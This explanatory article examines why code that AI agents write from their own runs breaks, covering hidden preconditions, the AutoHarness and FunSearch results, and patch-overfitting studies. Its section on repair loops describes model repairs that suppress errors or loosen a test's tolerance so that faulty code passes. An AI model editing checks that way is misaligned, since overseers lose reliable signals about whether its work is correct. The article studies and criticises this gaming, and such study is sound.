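# Brittleness of code that AI agents write from their own runs: hidden preconditions, edge-case workarounds and the checks meant to catch them

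## Agents that write and reuse their own code

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions one at a time. The model receives an observation, such as the contents of a file or the state of a game, picks an action, receives the result, and continues until the task ends or fails. Early agents worked out every task from scratch. Many now write code based on their earlier runs and reuse it on similar tasks, so they don't have to reason through the same steps again. But the code comes from a limited number of runs, and when an agent stores it, nobody knows for certain how it will behave in situations those runs did not include.

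### From a run to a stored program

An agent might have the daily job of reporting the average time patients waited at a clinic. For the first few days, it opens the clinic's log, adds up the waiting times, divides by the number of rows, and sends the result to the manager. The software around the model records what the agent observed, what it did and how the run ended. The record of one run is called a rollout. After some days, a language model, often the same one, goes through the rollouts and writes a function that does the whole calculation in one call. This function is an example of synthesised code, which is code that an agent writes from its own rollouts or from the failures in them.

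Before the function is stored, it has to pass an admission check. The check might run the function on logs from earlier days and compare the answers with the figures the agent sent at the time, or it might ask a second model whether the output looks right. If the function fails, the model that wrote it gets the objection and tries again. If it passes, it goes into a library with a short description. On later days the agent finds the function by searching the descriptions and calls it, and newer functions may call it too.

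Systems differ mainly in how they turn records of past runs into code. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish four operations in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*: selecting the runs worth learning from, condensing them into general lessons, organising them into a structured memory, and packaging them as workflows or executable modules. Many systems chain these operations together.

Five kinds of code come out of this loop:

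- A skill is a stored procedure that the agent can call again, as a program or as written instructions. The clinic function is one.
- A harness is the code around the model that feeds it observations and checks or carries out its actions; in the AutoHarness system, for example, a model writes the part that blocks illegal moves in games.
- A policy is a program that picks the actions itself, so that the agent can act without calling the model at every step.
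- A code world model is a program that predicts an environment's next state, legal actions and rewards, which lets an agent try out moves in simulation first.
- A software patch is a change to an existing program, usually to remove a fault that someone has reported.

Papers use these terms more loosely than this list does. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for the whole layer of tools, memory, permissions and feedback channels around a model, and calls whatever the agent writes inside that layer "agent-initiated code artifacts". *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "Code as World" for a record of the objects, relations and progress in a robot's surroundings. This record describes the present state, whereas a code world model in the sense above predicts the next one.

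### Code as Policies and Voyager

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one of the two main sources of this approach, used OpenAI's Codex model to write Python programs that controlled robots. The prompt contained example commands with matching code. Given a new command, such as stacking the blocks in the empty bowl, the model wrote a program that called ready-made functions for finding objects and moving the arm. If the program called a function that did not exist, the system had the model write it, so a collection of reusable functions could build up over time. On simulated table-top tasks whose instructions and objects were both absent from the prompt, the programs succeeded in 80% of trials on tasks with many steps and 62% on tasks that required geometric precision.

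Before running the code, the system checked only that it contained no import statements, no special variables beginning with two underscores and no calls to two Python functions that run arbitrary text as code. These checks limit what a program can access but don't show whether it will do what the command asked. Liang and colleagues list among their limitations that they could not tell beforehand whether a response would be correct. Their system also wrote programs from instructions and examples, and did not yet turn recorded runs into code.

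*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) added that step in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools from them. GPT-4 proposed a task suited to the agent's situation and then wrote a program for it, which it was instructed to make generic and reusable. The system ran the program and returned any code interpreter errors along with messages from the game, such as that an iron chestplate needs seven more iron ingots. A second instance of GPT-4 received the agent's new state, judged whether the program had achieved the task and, if not, suggested changes. After four failed rounds, the agent moved on to another task. The system stored each accepted program in the library under a numerical encoding of its description, and for each later task it fetched the five stored programs that matched best.

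With the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the agent discovered 63 distinct items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as competing agents. The library also helped with new tasks. In a fresh world with an empty inventory, the agent completed four unfamiliar tasks in all three attempts at each, after 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without the library, it needed 26 to 36 rounds and failed one attempt at a diamond pickaxe. The agent attempted each task only three times, but it needed fewer rounds with the library on all four.

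The judge was the most important source of feedback. When Wang and colleagues removed it, the number of discovered items fell by 73%. That figure measures how much the judge helped the agent progress in the game, not how often its verdicts were right. They report occasional mistakes, such as a failure to recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. Rejecting a successful program wastes a round, but accepting a faulty one would put it into the library, where later programs can build on it. Even a correct verdict covers only one run from one starting state, and Voyager does not try the program from a different state before storing it.

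### How common the practice had become by 2026

*TalentRL* (2026), itself a system of this type, lists a dozen others that update a library of skills from an agent's experience. Four of them leave the underlying model unchanged, and eight train it alongside the library. The settings go well beyond games. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) covers agents that operate desktop applications and turn their sessions and an evaluator's feedback into a versioned library. *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) describes a similar loop for embodied agents, in which the agent reviews its own records and the system stores failure cases next to the reusable code.

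Agents can now draw on millions of skill files in public repositories. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced a common format for skills, a folder with an instruction file named SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts. By July 2026 Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026), in *GitSkills*, had collected 3,797,117 such files from 282,200 public GitHub repositories. Only some of these belong to the loop described above. Most are instructions in ordinary language, and people wrote an unknown share of them. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, examined 84,200 skills with edit histories and found scripts in 14.6%. In a different collection of about 138,000 files, *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) found explicit marks of AI authorship in 14.4%, a lower bound because many generated files carry no mark. Neither figure measures how many skills agents wrote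 from their own runs.

Checking is the least settled part of the practice. Huang and colleagues found steps for validating results in only 35.2% of skills, and instructions for recovering from failure in 49.6%. A language model labelled the skills, matching human labels 88% of the time. Agent systems also differ in how they check skills. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* that systems such as SkillOpt and SkillFoundry keep a rewritten skill only when a verifier, a set of validation tasks or feedback from the environment supports it, whereas the Hermes Agent by default edits skills without testing them.

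Their own experiment tested unchecked rewriting. Six models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, each rewrote expert skills thirty times. They were told to identify problems and improve the text, but had no task, run or verdict to work from. On SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks with automatic checks, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 percentage points after the first rewrite and by 14.6 after the thirtieth, when all six agents did worse than with the original skills. This shows that a model told to improve a skill can steadily damage it. The models rewrote only the instructions, not the accompanying scripts. The main comparison also has no group that rewrote under a check, so the drop does not measure how much an admission check would help.

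### Preconditions, postconditions and verifiers

The theory of programming has a compact notation for what a piece of code needs and what it delivers. The Hoare triple, after the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who introduced the idea in 1969, has the form

{P} C {Q}

where C is the code, P is its precondition and Q its postcondition. It means that if P is true when C starts, Q is true when C finishes. In its original form the triple leaves open whether C finishes at all. A stronger reading, total correctness, adds that it does finish, and without crashing. Agents' code calls for the stronger reading, because a crash is one of the failures that matter.

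A triple does not specify what happens when P is false. The code may crash, return a wrong answer or happen to work. A precondition is therefore harmless if the caller knows about it and satisfies it, or if the code tests for it. A hidden precondition is one that the code relies on but neither states nor checks.

The usual formats for skills offer less protection here than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues formally define a skill as an instruction document, auxiliary resources and a set of applicability conditions. Although P would seem to belong among the applicability conditions, these govern when an agent should retrieve and apply the skill, and systems express them as metadata, descriptions or numerical encodings. The description "computes the average waiting time" fits the task equally well on a day with no patients. *Skill-V* (2026) comes closer to a Hoare triple by requiring every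 skill to specify the conditions under which it applies and the observable behaviour to expect when an agent follows it.

A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects code or its result, such as a test suite, a program that inspects the final state, a model acting as judge, or a proof checker. An admission check is a verifier that code must pass before an agent stores or uses it. Gao and colleagues argue that the verifier should be independent of the model, because a critic from the same model would confirm that model's errors. This is a good reason to prefer tests to self-review, but independence doesn't ensure that the tests cover every case. If neither the model nor the person who wrote the tests thought of an empty log, the tests will pass code that fails on one.

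A sandbox is an isolated environment where code can run without affecting anything outside it. Minecraft was in effect a sandbox for Voyager, and Wang and colleagues warn that physical robots would need additional safety constraints. A sandbox contains the damage from a faulty program, but a verifier must examine what happened inside to determine whether the program worked.

### The waiting-time function

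Suppose the clinic's agent has written this function, in which each row of the log holds one patient's wait in minutes:

```python
def average_wait(rows):
    return sum(row.minutes for row in rows) / len(rows)
```

For waits of 10, 20 and 60 minutes it returns 30. The clinic was open on every day the agent had worked, so every rollout had at least one row, and the admission check, which replayed those same days, accepted the function. The triple that holds for it is

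{the log has at least one row} average_wait {the result is the mean of the waits in the log}

and the left-hand side appears nowhere in the function, its description or its test. Non-emptiness is a hidden precondition. It is not the only one: the function also relies on the log being in minutes, and a log in seconds would yield a figure sixty times too large with no error at all.

On a public holiday the log is empty, the function divides by zero, and the program crashes. A model receives the error message and inserts two lines at the top of the function:

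```python
    if len(rows) == 0:
        return 0
```

The test for the repair runs the function on an empty log and checks only that it doesn't crash. The function passes, so the new version replaces the old one in the library. Some weeks later, another program uses the function to rank a group of clinics by average wait. The function returns 0 for a clinic that was closed, so the program ranks that clinic as the best.

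The repair is a workaround, a change that makes an observed failure disappear without establishing the right behaviour for that kind of case. An empty list has no mean, so the function could have returned an explicit "no data" value, or stopped with an error that identifies the cause and left the decision to its caller. The better choice depends on what the caller does with the answer. The two added lines look sensible on their own, and they would be correct in a function that returns the total waiting time, since the sum over no rows is 0. A reader needs the function's postcondition to tell the workaround from a proper repair.

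The two versions passed their checks for different reasons. A check runs code on some inputs and examines some property of the results, so passing it establishes that property only for those inputs. The first check had no empty log among its inputs. The second had one, but tested only that the code didn't crash, which is much weaker than the postcondition. If a case is an input paired with its correct result, both checks lacked the case that mattered. Logically, passing a check shows nothing about cases outside it, unless the verifier covers all inputs at once, for instance by deriving the precondition formally, or there is some further reason to expect the missing cases to behave like the tested ones. Only experiments can settle how good such reasons are for code that agents write.

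## How rollouts leave hidden preconditions in code

The clinic's function crashed on a public holiday because every log the agent had seen contained at least one row. An agent's code can come to depend on anything else that stays constant while the agent works. If a website always appears in English during the agent's runs, code that clicks the button labelled "Search" works every time, and so does code that first checks the page's language. The two programs behave identically in every recorded run, so a check that replays those runs accepts both.

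An agent also can't tell from its runs alone which constants are rules and which just happened to stay the same. A chess board always has eight rows, so a chess program can safely contain the number 8. A Minesweeper board may have ten mines in every game an agent has played and forty in the next. Both numbers look fixed in the records, and the agent needs outside knowledge to tell them apart. Language models have a good deal of this knowledge, and one may well add a check for an empty log without ever having encountered one, but nothing in the runs requires that check.

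In *CODESKILL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty for coding agents, whose records mix reusable knowledge with "task-specific or accidental details". They trained a small model to write and maintain skills, which includes dropping candidates that are too specific. The model makes that decision using the candidate and similar stored skills, but no new runs. If all the earlier runs shared the same accidental detail, the model has little evidence that it is accidental.

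### Constants fitted to one kind of problem

The clearest examples of hidden preconditions are numbers written directly into the code. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin with enough room, using as few bins as possible. A standard rule, Best-Fit, picks the fullest bin that the item fits in. FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2023, had a language model write functions that score the bins, ran each function on a set of training problems and kept the best. It did not learn from an agent's own rollouts, but the training problems played the same role, because the code only had to work on them.

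*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) analyses the function FunSearch produced for items of 20 to 100 units and bins of 150 units. The paper reduces the function's list of numerical thresholds to two rules. If the item would leave at most about 7 units free in some bin, the function picks the fullest such bin. Otherwise it picks the first bin that would have more than 21 units free. It avoids leaving amounts in between because no item is smaller than 20 units, so a bin with 15 units free, for example, could never take another item and that space would be wasted. On problems with 500 items, the function used about 2% fewer bins than Best-Fit.

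The second rule makes sense only because of the smallest item size, which appears nowhere in the function. If every item had size 1, the function would fill each bin to 128 units and then open a new one, because one more item would leave 21 units free. With 22 units empty in every bin, it would need about 17% more bins than Best-Fit, which would fill each one completely. The function also relies on a long stream of items, since keeping space open helps only if enough items come to use it. With fewer than 90 items, it did worse than Best-Fit even on the item sizes it was made for.

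A second FunSearch function, made for item sizes that cluster around 40 units, relies on the order of its input. Its last step subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score, so a caller who sorted the bins first would get different decisions and no error message. Herrmann and Pallez could not work out from the code what this function does, so they ran experiments and found that it, too, avoids leaving a bin with less than about 20 units free. That threshold does not appear in the code, so a reviewer looking for suspicious numbers would have missed it.

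*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested both functions, along with three others written by language models, on 6,064 problems from twelve collections. Best-Fit had the best overall score. The order-dependent function was the worst of the ten methods on every collection, measured by the number of bins used beyond the theoretical minimum. The function with the thresholds came second overall, probably because its thresholds hardly ever came into play. In nine of the twelve collections the bins hold 1,000 units or more, so most placements leave more than 21 units free, and the function then takes the first bin with room.

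### Labels, text formats and starting states

Code that operates websites depends on names that other people choose and change. In *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), an agent based on GPT-4o explored websites, practised tasks and turned successful attempts into Python functions. One function, which identifies pills on Drugs.com, opens a fixed address, clicks a link labelled "Agree and Continue", fills in the pill's features and presses the search button. According to the usage log in the function's description, an earlier version had trouble with that button because several elements on the page matched "Search". The new version finds the button by the names of its style classes, which the site's designers can change without any visible effect on the page. The function also clicks the consent link without checking that it is there, so it would fail if the site did not ask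 for consent.

Zheng and colleagues anticipated some of these problems in their prompts. They told the model to begin every function by opening a particular page, so that the function would not depend on which page the browser was already on. They also warned the model against matching exact numbers in labels. A function that looks for "See reviews (194)" stops working when someone adds a review, so the model should match any number instead.

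Other instructions in the same prompts also add hidden preconditions to the code. The model must leave out any step that closes a cookie banner, on the assumption that later calls won't need it. That assumption holds in a browser that remembers the visitor's choice but fails in a fresh one. The agent must also keep every site in English while it explores, so the functions it writes look for English labels. Opening a page sets the address but doesn't control whether the user is logged in or what is already in the shopping basket. The functions still raised the agent's success rate on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, from 22.6% to 29.8%.

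*Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) lists screen coordinates, page structure, layout and login state as things that change constantly and break recorded actions. It proposes storing skills in ordinary language instead, so the agent has to find the right button each time. This removes many hard-coded values, but the agent must also work out the individual steps again, which stored code was meant to avoid.

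Code for text environments reads its information from a string, so it relies on the string's format. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had a model write code that blocks illegal moves in text games. Some of the games printed a list of available moves below the board. Lou and colleagues removed these lists because the code could have copied its answer from them, and would then have worked only in games that printed the list. The code written without the lists still relies on the symbols of the board. In Minesweeper, for instance, it treats a full stop as an unopened cell.

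For robots, the starting state includes the position of every object on the table. *HexaShell* (2026) describes a skill for making toast, drawn from development runs, that advises against passing slices from one robot arm to the other. In three cluttered layouts, the agent with this skill carried each slice with a single arm and dropped or lost one. Without the skill, the agent passed the slices between its arms and succeeded. The advice may work only when one arm has enough free space to do the whole job.

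### Keeping only the runs that succeeded

SkillWeaver's prompt forbids the model from writing a function based on a failed attempt, because a failure does not show what a good function would look like. *WALT* (2025) notes that several web-agent systems, including Agent Skill Induction, typically learn only from successful runs, and warns that the resulting skills can be brittle.

Keeping only successful runs can make a condition that varied look constant. Suppose an agent searches a shop ten times, finds products nine times, and fails the tenth time because the results page is empty. If the system discards the tenth run, it loses the only evidence that a search can come back empty, and the resulting function may open the first result without checking that there is one. *SkillForge* (2026) uses failed runs too, but its prompt tells the model to draw the procedure from successful runs and to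 use failed ones only to sharpen the description of when the skill applies.

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built written skills from sets of five runs, ranging from five successes to five failures. They tested two agents, one using GPT-5.3-Codex and the other Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on three benchmarks. Skills from five successes did best in four of the six comparisons, and skills from a mixture did best in the other two. Skills from five failures came last in all six, below the same agent with no skill. With GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2, for example, the success rate was 59.4% without a skill, 75.5% with a skill from five successes, 78.1% with one from three successes and two failures, and 51.6% with one from five failures.

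The model that writes the skill also needs to know which runs failed. When Jiang and colleagues removed the labels, success with Gemini on the same benchmark and the same three-to-two mixture fell from 74.6% to 40.0%. This is a sound practical reason to prefer successful runs. However, the experiment used tasks matched to the runs behind each skill, and an average over familiar tasks is weak evidence about unfamiliar conditions, where failed runs should be most useful.

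Jiang and colleagues found signs of missed conditions. In 10.0% of the runs with a skill, the agent misapplied or ignored the skill's guidance. Often the guidance was plausible, but the agent followed it mechanically, overlooked a condition or carried over an assumption that no longer held. A language model sorted the runs into these categories. Because the 10.0% includes runs in which the agent ignored the skill, the share due to hidden preconditions must be smaller.

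### How many runs it takes to meet a rare case

Some conditions do vary, but so rarely that the agent may never see it happen. Suppose a case turns up in a rollout with probability p, independently of the other rollouts. One rollout misses it with probability 1 − p, so n rollouts all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n

If the case occurs in one rollout in a thousand, 300 rollouts miss it with probability 0.999^300, or about 74%. It takes about 3,000 rollouts to reduce that to 5%. Most environments have more than one rare case. With ten equally rare, independent cases, 3,000 rollouts still miss at least one about 40% of the time. A game's rarely used rules are such cases, and they are a particular problem for code world models.

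The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate of a program that has run n times without failing. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of n clean runs would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is an upper limit with 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs the limit is 1%, so a program that agents call 10,000 times a day could still fail 100 times a day.

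These figures hold only if later runs come from the same distribution as the sample. If the clinic's trial includes no holidays, it will never produce an empty log, however long it runs. The agent's own habits also affect the distribution. A web agent that always reaches a product page through the search box never records what happens when someone opens the page directly.

The runs also have to be independent. A thousand moves in one game share a board and often a strategy, so they provide less evidence than a thousand independent trials.

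### AutoHarness

Google DeepMind's AutoHarness experiment of March 2026 illustrates these limits well, because its admission check was stricter than most and Lou and colleagues published detailed results. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model that often broke the rules of games. Illegal moves had accounted for 78% of its losses in a Kaggle chess competition.

For each game, the model writes two functions. `propose_action` takes the board as text and returns a move. `is_legal_action` takes the board and a move and returns whether the move is legal. During training, the code plays ten copies of the game at once for up to 1,000 steps, and a run stops at the first illegal move or crash. The system combines the errors from up to five failed steps into a report, then gives the model the report and the code for a rewrite.

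If `is_legal_action` accepted the illegal move, the model refines both that function and `propose_action`. If it rejected the move, the model refines only `propose_action`. The rule has no case for a legal move that `is_legal_action` rejects, so a chess harness that never proposed castling, and rejected it whenever the model suggested it, could pass with a perfect score.

The system keeps every version of the code in a tree and chooses the next one to refine by Thompson sampling. It has an uncertain estimate of the share of each version's moves that are legal, draws a random value from each estimate, and picks the version with the highest draw. Versions that have done well are picked most often, but a version with few trials is sometimes picked too, because its estimate covers a wide range of values. Training ends when a version makes only legal moves or when time runs out.

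The experiment covered 145 games from the TextArena collection. In the 32 games the team later used to evaluate play, training took 14.5 iterations on average, with 64 for chess and one for the peg-jumping puzzle PegJump. The team then tested each harness on new rollouts of 1,000 steps, with ten random seeds per game. Every move was legal in all 145 games.

During play, Gemini 2.5 Flash suggests a move and `is_legal_action` checks it. If the function rejects the move, the model tries again with a warning in its prompt. Over 40 matches in each of 16 two-player games, Flash with its harness won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. In 16 single-player games it earned an average reward of 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.673 for Flash alone.

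Lou and colleagues also trained policies, which play without the model. Training scored each version on reward as well as legality, and ran for up to 256 iterations. The policies averaged 0.870 on the single-player games. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort averaged 0.844, although it beat the policies in five games, lost to them in three and tied in eight. It played each game only five times, while the policies played each twenty times. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5, so the comparison is weak evidence of how such code would fare against current ones.

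### Legal moves in the test and in play

Lou and colleagues state in their abstract that the harness prevents all illegal moves in the 145 games. Their appendix also gives the share of legal moves during actual play in the 16 single-player games, and with the harness this share is below 100% in seven of them:

| Game | Flash alone | Flash with harness | Policy in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| FifteenPuzzle | 84.70% | 96.59% | 100% |
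| RushHour | 82.17% | 97.24% | 100% |
| PegJump | 67.97% | 98.25% | 100% |
| Sokoban | 91.89% | 98.48% | 100% |
| LightsOut | 100% | 99.76% | 100% |
| Bandit | 99.76% | 99.77% | 100% |
| 2048 | 96.57% | 99.86% | 100% |

The harness clearly helped in most of these games, especially PegJump, but it let some illegal moves through. In FifteenPuzzle, 3.41% of moves were illegal. At that rate, the 10,000 test steps should have contained about 340 illegal moves, but they contained none. Chance is unlikely to explain this, even if many of the test steps were similar.

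Lou and colleagues do not explain the gap. One hypothesis is that the moves came from different sources. In training, the code generated its own moves, so `is_legal_action` mainly had to check the kinds of moves that `propose_action` produced. In play, it had to check Gemini's suggestions, which may have included illegal moves that the code never proposed. The policies fit this explanation, since they generate their own moves in both training and play, and all their moves were legal. But they also went through a separate and usually longer training, which could account for the difference. Another possibility is that a rejected move goes through after a limited number of retries, although the paper describes no such limit.

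If the first hypothesis is right, the harness also had a hidden precondition that the moves it checks must resemble the ones its partner function would propose. Running `is_legal_action` on moves that Gemini suggested, and comparing the results with whether the game accepts each move, would show whether the hypothesis is right.

Many of the 145 games are variants of one another, with larger boards or harder settings. Minesweeper accounts for four entries and Othello for six. Each harness was trained and tested on a single entry. Lou and colleagues did not try a harness from one variant on another, so the results don't show whether any of the code works on a board of a different size. Code with the board width hard-coded as 8 would have passed wherever the board was eight cells wide. *HarnessCompass* (2026), a later system that improves harnesses automatically, tests its results on 450 tasks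 kept out of the search and with other base models, which can at least detect a harness that fits only the tasks used to build it.

### A Minesweeper player that assumes ten mines

One of the programs that Lou and colleagues published plays Minesweeper, a game in which mines are hidden in a grid. Opening a safe cell reveals a digit that gives the number of mines in the surrounding cells, and opening a mine loses the game. The program is careful in most respects. It reads the board size from the text, first opens a cell near the centre, then applies three deduction rules to find cells that must be safe or must be mines. It guesses only when no cell is certainly safe.

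To guess, it estimates a risk for every unknown cell and opens the one with the lowest. If the cell touches one or more digits, each digit gives an estimate: the mines still missing around that digit, divided by the unknown cells around it. The program takes the average of these estimates. An isolated cell, which touches no digit, gets a figure for the board as a whole:

risk = max(0, 10 − mines located) / unknown cells

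The 10 is hard-coded, with a comment that a standard eight-by-eight board has ten mines. A person reading the source can find this assumption, but the function does not check it and the description omits it, so the precondition is hidden from an agent that calls the function relying on its description.

Suppose a larger board has 100 unknown cells, 40 of which hold mines, and the program has located none of the mines. It estimates the risk of opening an isolated cell as 10/100, or 0.10, when the true risk is about 0.40. A digit 1 elsewhere touches four unknown cells, and the program correctly estimates the risk for each as 0.25. Because 0.10 is lower than 0.25, the program opens the isolated cell, which is actually more dangerous.

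The estimate gets worse as the game goes on. Once the program has located ten mines, the formula gives every isolated cell a risk of 0, although 30 mines remain. With twelve located, the subtraction gives −2. A negative mine count could have exposed the false assumption, but the max function turns it into 0 and the program continues.

All of these moves are legal, because the rules allow a player to open any unopened cell, even one with a mine under it. The program would therefore get 100% on a legality test with any number of mines on the board. A test of the score could reveal the fault, and training did reward policies for their score. But if every training board had ten mines, as assumed in the comment, the constant was correct in every game the program played.

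## How repair after failure produces workarounds

When a program fails, an agent system usually shows the failure to a language model, which edits the code. After the public holiday, a repair of this kind left the clinic's function returning 0 for a closed clinic. Systems that synthesise code also use this procedure while first writing it. Voyager passed interpreter errors to GPT-4, and AutoHarness passed failed moves to Gemini. The procedure fixes many faults, but it tends to produce workarounds when the check is weak and the proper repair is hard to find.

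### The repair loop

When a program fails on some case, the system gives the model the code, the input, the error message and often a trace of the function calls that led to the error. The model returns an edited program, and the system reruns the failing case, usually with older tests. If anything still fails, the system sends the model the new error message, and this repeats until everything passes and the edited program replaces the old one.

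The loop keeps the first edit that passes, even if a better one exists, and this favors narrow edits for two reasons. First, the error message identifies the line where the program stopped, which may not be where the mistake is. For example, the clinic's function stopped at a division, but the open question was what to report for a day without patients. Second, a narrow edit is less likely to break tests that already pass, because an edit that affects only the failing input can't change the result for any other.

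Suppose that each attempt produces a correct repair with probability c and a workaround that passes the check with probability w, and otherwise fails and leads to another attempt. If the attempts are independent, the loop eventually ends in a workaround with probability

w / (c + w)

That is about 14% for an easy fault with c = 0.6 and w = 0.1, and about 67% for a hard fault with c = 0.05 and the same w. Real attempts are not independent, because the model learns from earlier objections, but the calculation shows why workarounds should be most common for hard faults.

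*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence on software patches, reports results from an experiment on 449 software tasks that fit this expectation. A model wrote a first patch for each task and then refined it against automatically generated tests, while the benchmark's own tests stayed hidden. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 first patches passed the generated tests, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden ones. After refinement, 251 patches passed the generated tests, and 64 of those (25.5%) failed the hidden ones. With GPT-4o, that failure rate rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

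These shares rose only slightly, but the added patches failed the hidden tests much more often than the first ones. With refinement, the number of Claude's patches that passed the generated tests rose by a net 22, and the number that passed them but failed the hidden tests rose by 14. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 13. The loop was still useful, since it produced eight or nine more patches per model that passed both sets of tests. But a patch that passes only after several rounds deserves a closer look than one that passes at once. Both models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

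### Five common workarounds

Suppose the clinic's function crashes because one row of the log has "n/a" instead of a number, or because another program is still writing to the log. The table shows five workarounds that a model might try. The second row mentions an exception, which is the signal a program raises when an operation fails. It stops the program unless some code handles it.

| Edit | Result of the check | What happens to users later |
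|---|---|---|
| Extra branch for one input: skip rows that contain "n/a" | The log that caused the crash now gives an average | Another clinic writes "unknown", and the function crashes again |
| Swallowed exception: ignore any error in a row and continue | No crash | The log format changes, half the rows become unreadable, and the average covers only the other half |
| Default value: count an unreadable wait as 0 | The function returns a number | The average is too low, and falls further as more waits are missing |
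| Fixed delay: wait two seconds before opening the log | The log is complete when the function reads it | On a busy day writing takes three seconds, and the function averages part of the log |
| Loosened comparison: let the test accept answers within five minutes of the right one | An answer that is three minutes off now passes | Later versions can be wrong by up to five minutes and still pass |

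Like the fixed delay, retrying a failed log read helps when the cause is temporary but otherwise only postpones the failure.

Any of these edits can be correct, depending on the program. Skipping unreadable rows is reasonable if the clinic has decided to leave them out of its average, and retrying is a normal way to handle an unreliable network.

When these repairs are workarounds, some are easier to discover than others. With the extra branch, other unreadable entries still crash the function, so the next one will prompt another repair. A swallowed exception or a default value removes the error message that would have prompted that repair, and other programs in the agent's library receive a normal-looking number. The loosened comparison weakens the check itself, so it affects every later version of the function.

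The survey *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) lists patches that suppress symptoms without meeting the specification as a persistent risk of repair by language models. The studies below measure how many wrong patches pass, but they don't count these five types separately.

### Plausible and correct patches

The problem is older than language models. In the early 2010s, researchers built "generate-and-validate" systems, which try many edits to a faulty program and keep those that pass its tests. GenProg, the best known, deletes code or copies in code from elsewhere in the same program, and combines the more successful edits over many rounds.

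In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the published patches of GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. They called a patch plausible if it produces correct output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removes the defect. Earlier evaluations had counted accepted patches as fixes.

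| System | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

Most of the reported fixes were not even plausible, because some of the tests didn't check the program's output, only that it ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for a normal finish. A patch could therefore pass by making the program stop early. The test of the clinic's repair had the same weakness, since it checked only that the function didn't crash.

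Most of the plausible patches were wrong too. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single edit that removed functionality, such as deleting a block of code or returning early from a function. Some removed useful features or introduced security holes. To test how much the elaborate search contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the other systems.

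When Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again, it produced no patches. One likely reason is that few of the edits it could make were correct repairs. Another system, SPR, could generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could generate only 3 of these patches. Even a system that can generate correct patches may find wrong ones first. Long and Rinard, whose analysis Wu and colleagues summarise, found that plausible but wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude in the sets of edits that SPR and its successor Prophet search.

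Also in 2015, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, measured the same problem with a method from machine learning. They used one set of tests to construct each patch and a separate set to evaluate it. A patch overfits when it passes the first set but fails some of the second, because it fits the tests used to construct it rather than the task. They studied 998 faulty versions of six small C programs, submitted by students in an introductory course. Each assignment had tests that the instructor wrote from the requirements and tests that a tool generated to cover every branch of a model solution.

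Patches from GenProg and RSRepair often broke behaviour that the first set of tests did not cover. Test suites that covered more of the code led to better patches, as did using the instructor's tests instead of generated ones. Removing unnecessary edits from a patch did not reduce overfitting. When a program already passed most tests, RSRepair often made it worse. The students overfitted too, and neither tool did significantly better than they did. The instructor's versions of the programs were only 13 to 24 lines long, which made thorough testing possible, but the results are weak evidence about large software projects.

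### Comparing an agent's patch with the developers' patch

Language models can write repairs that GenProg could not have produced, and researchers now usually test them on real software. SWE-bench uses reported issues from 12 Python projects. An agent receives the text of an issue and the code from that time, then writes a patch without seeing the tests used to evaluate it. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened.

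For each task, the benchmark also includes the patch that the project's developers wrote. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) uses this patch for differential testing, which runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for differences in behaviour. Its tool, PatchDiff, creates tests that pass with either the developers' patch or the agent's patch and fail with the other.

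PatchDiff runs the project's tests and records the chain of function calls from each test to the code that either patch changed. From these chains, it selects up to ten functions that the developers' tests call directly, preferring those closest to the changed code. For each function, the model GPT-4o mini receives both patches, the surrounding code and examples of how the tests reach the function, then writes ten test files meant to distinguish the two patches. The model gets two rounds to fix tests that fail with both. PatchDiff then runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other, which removes most tests whose results vary by chance.

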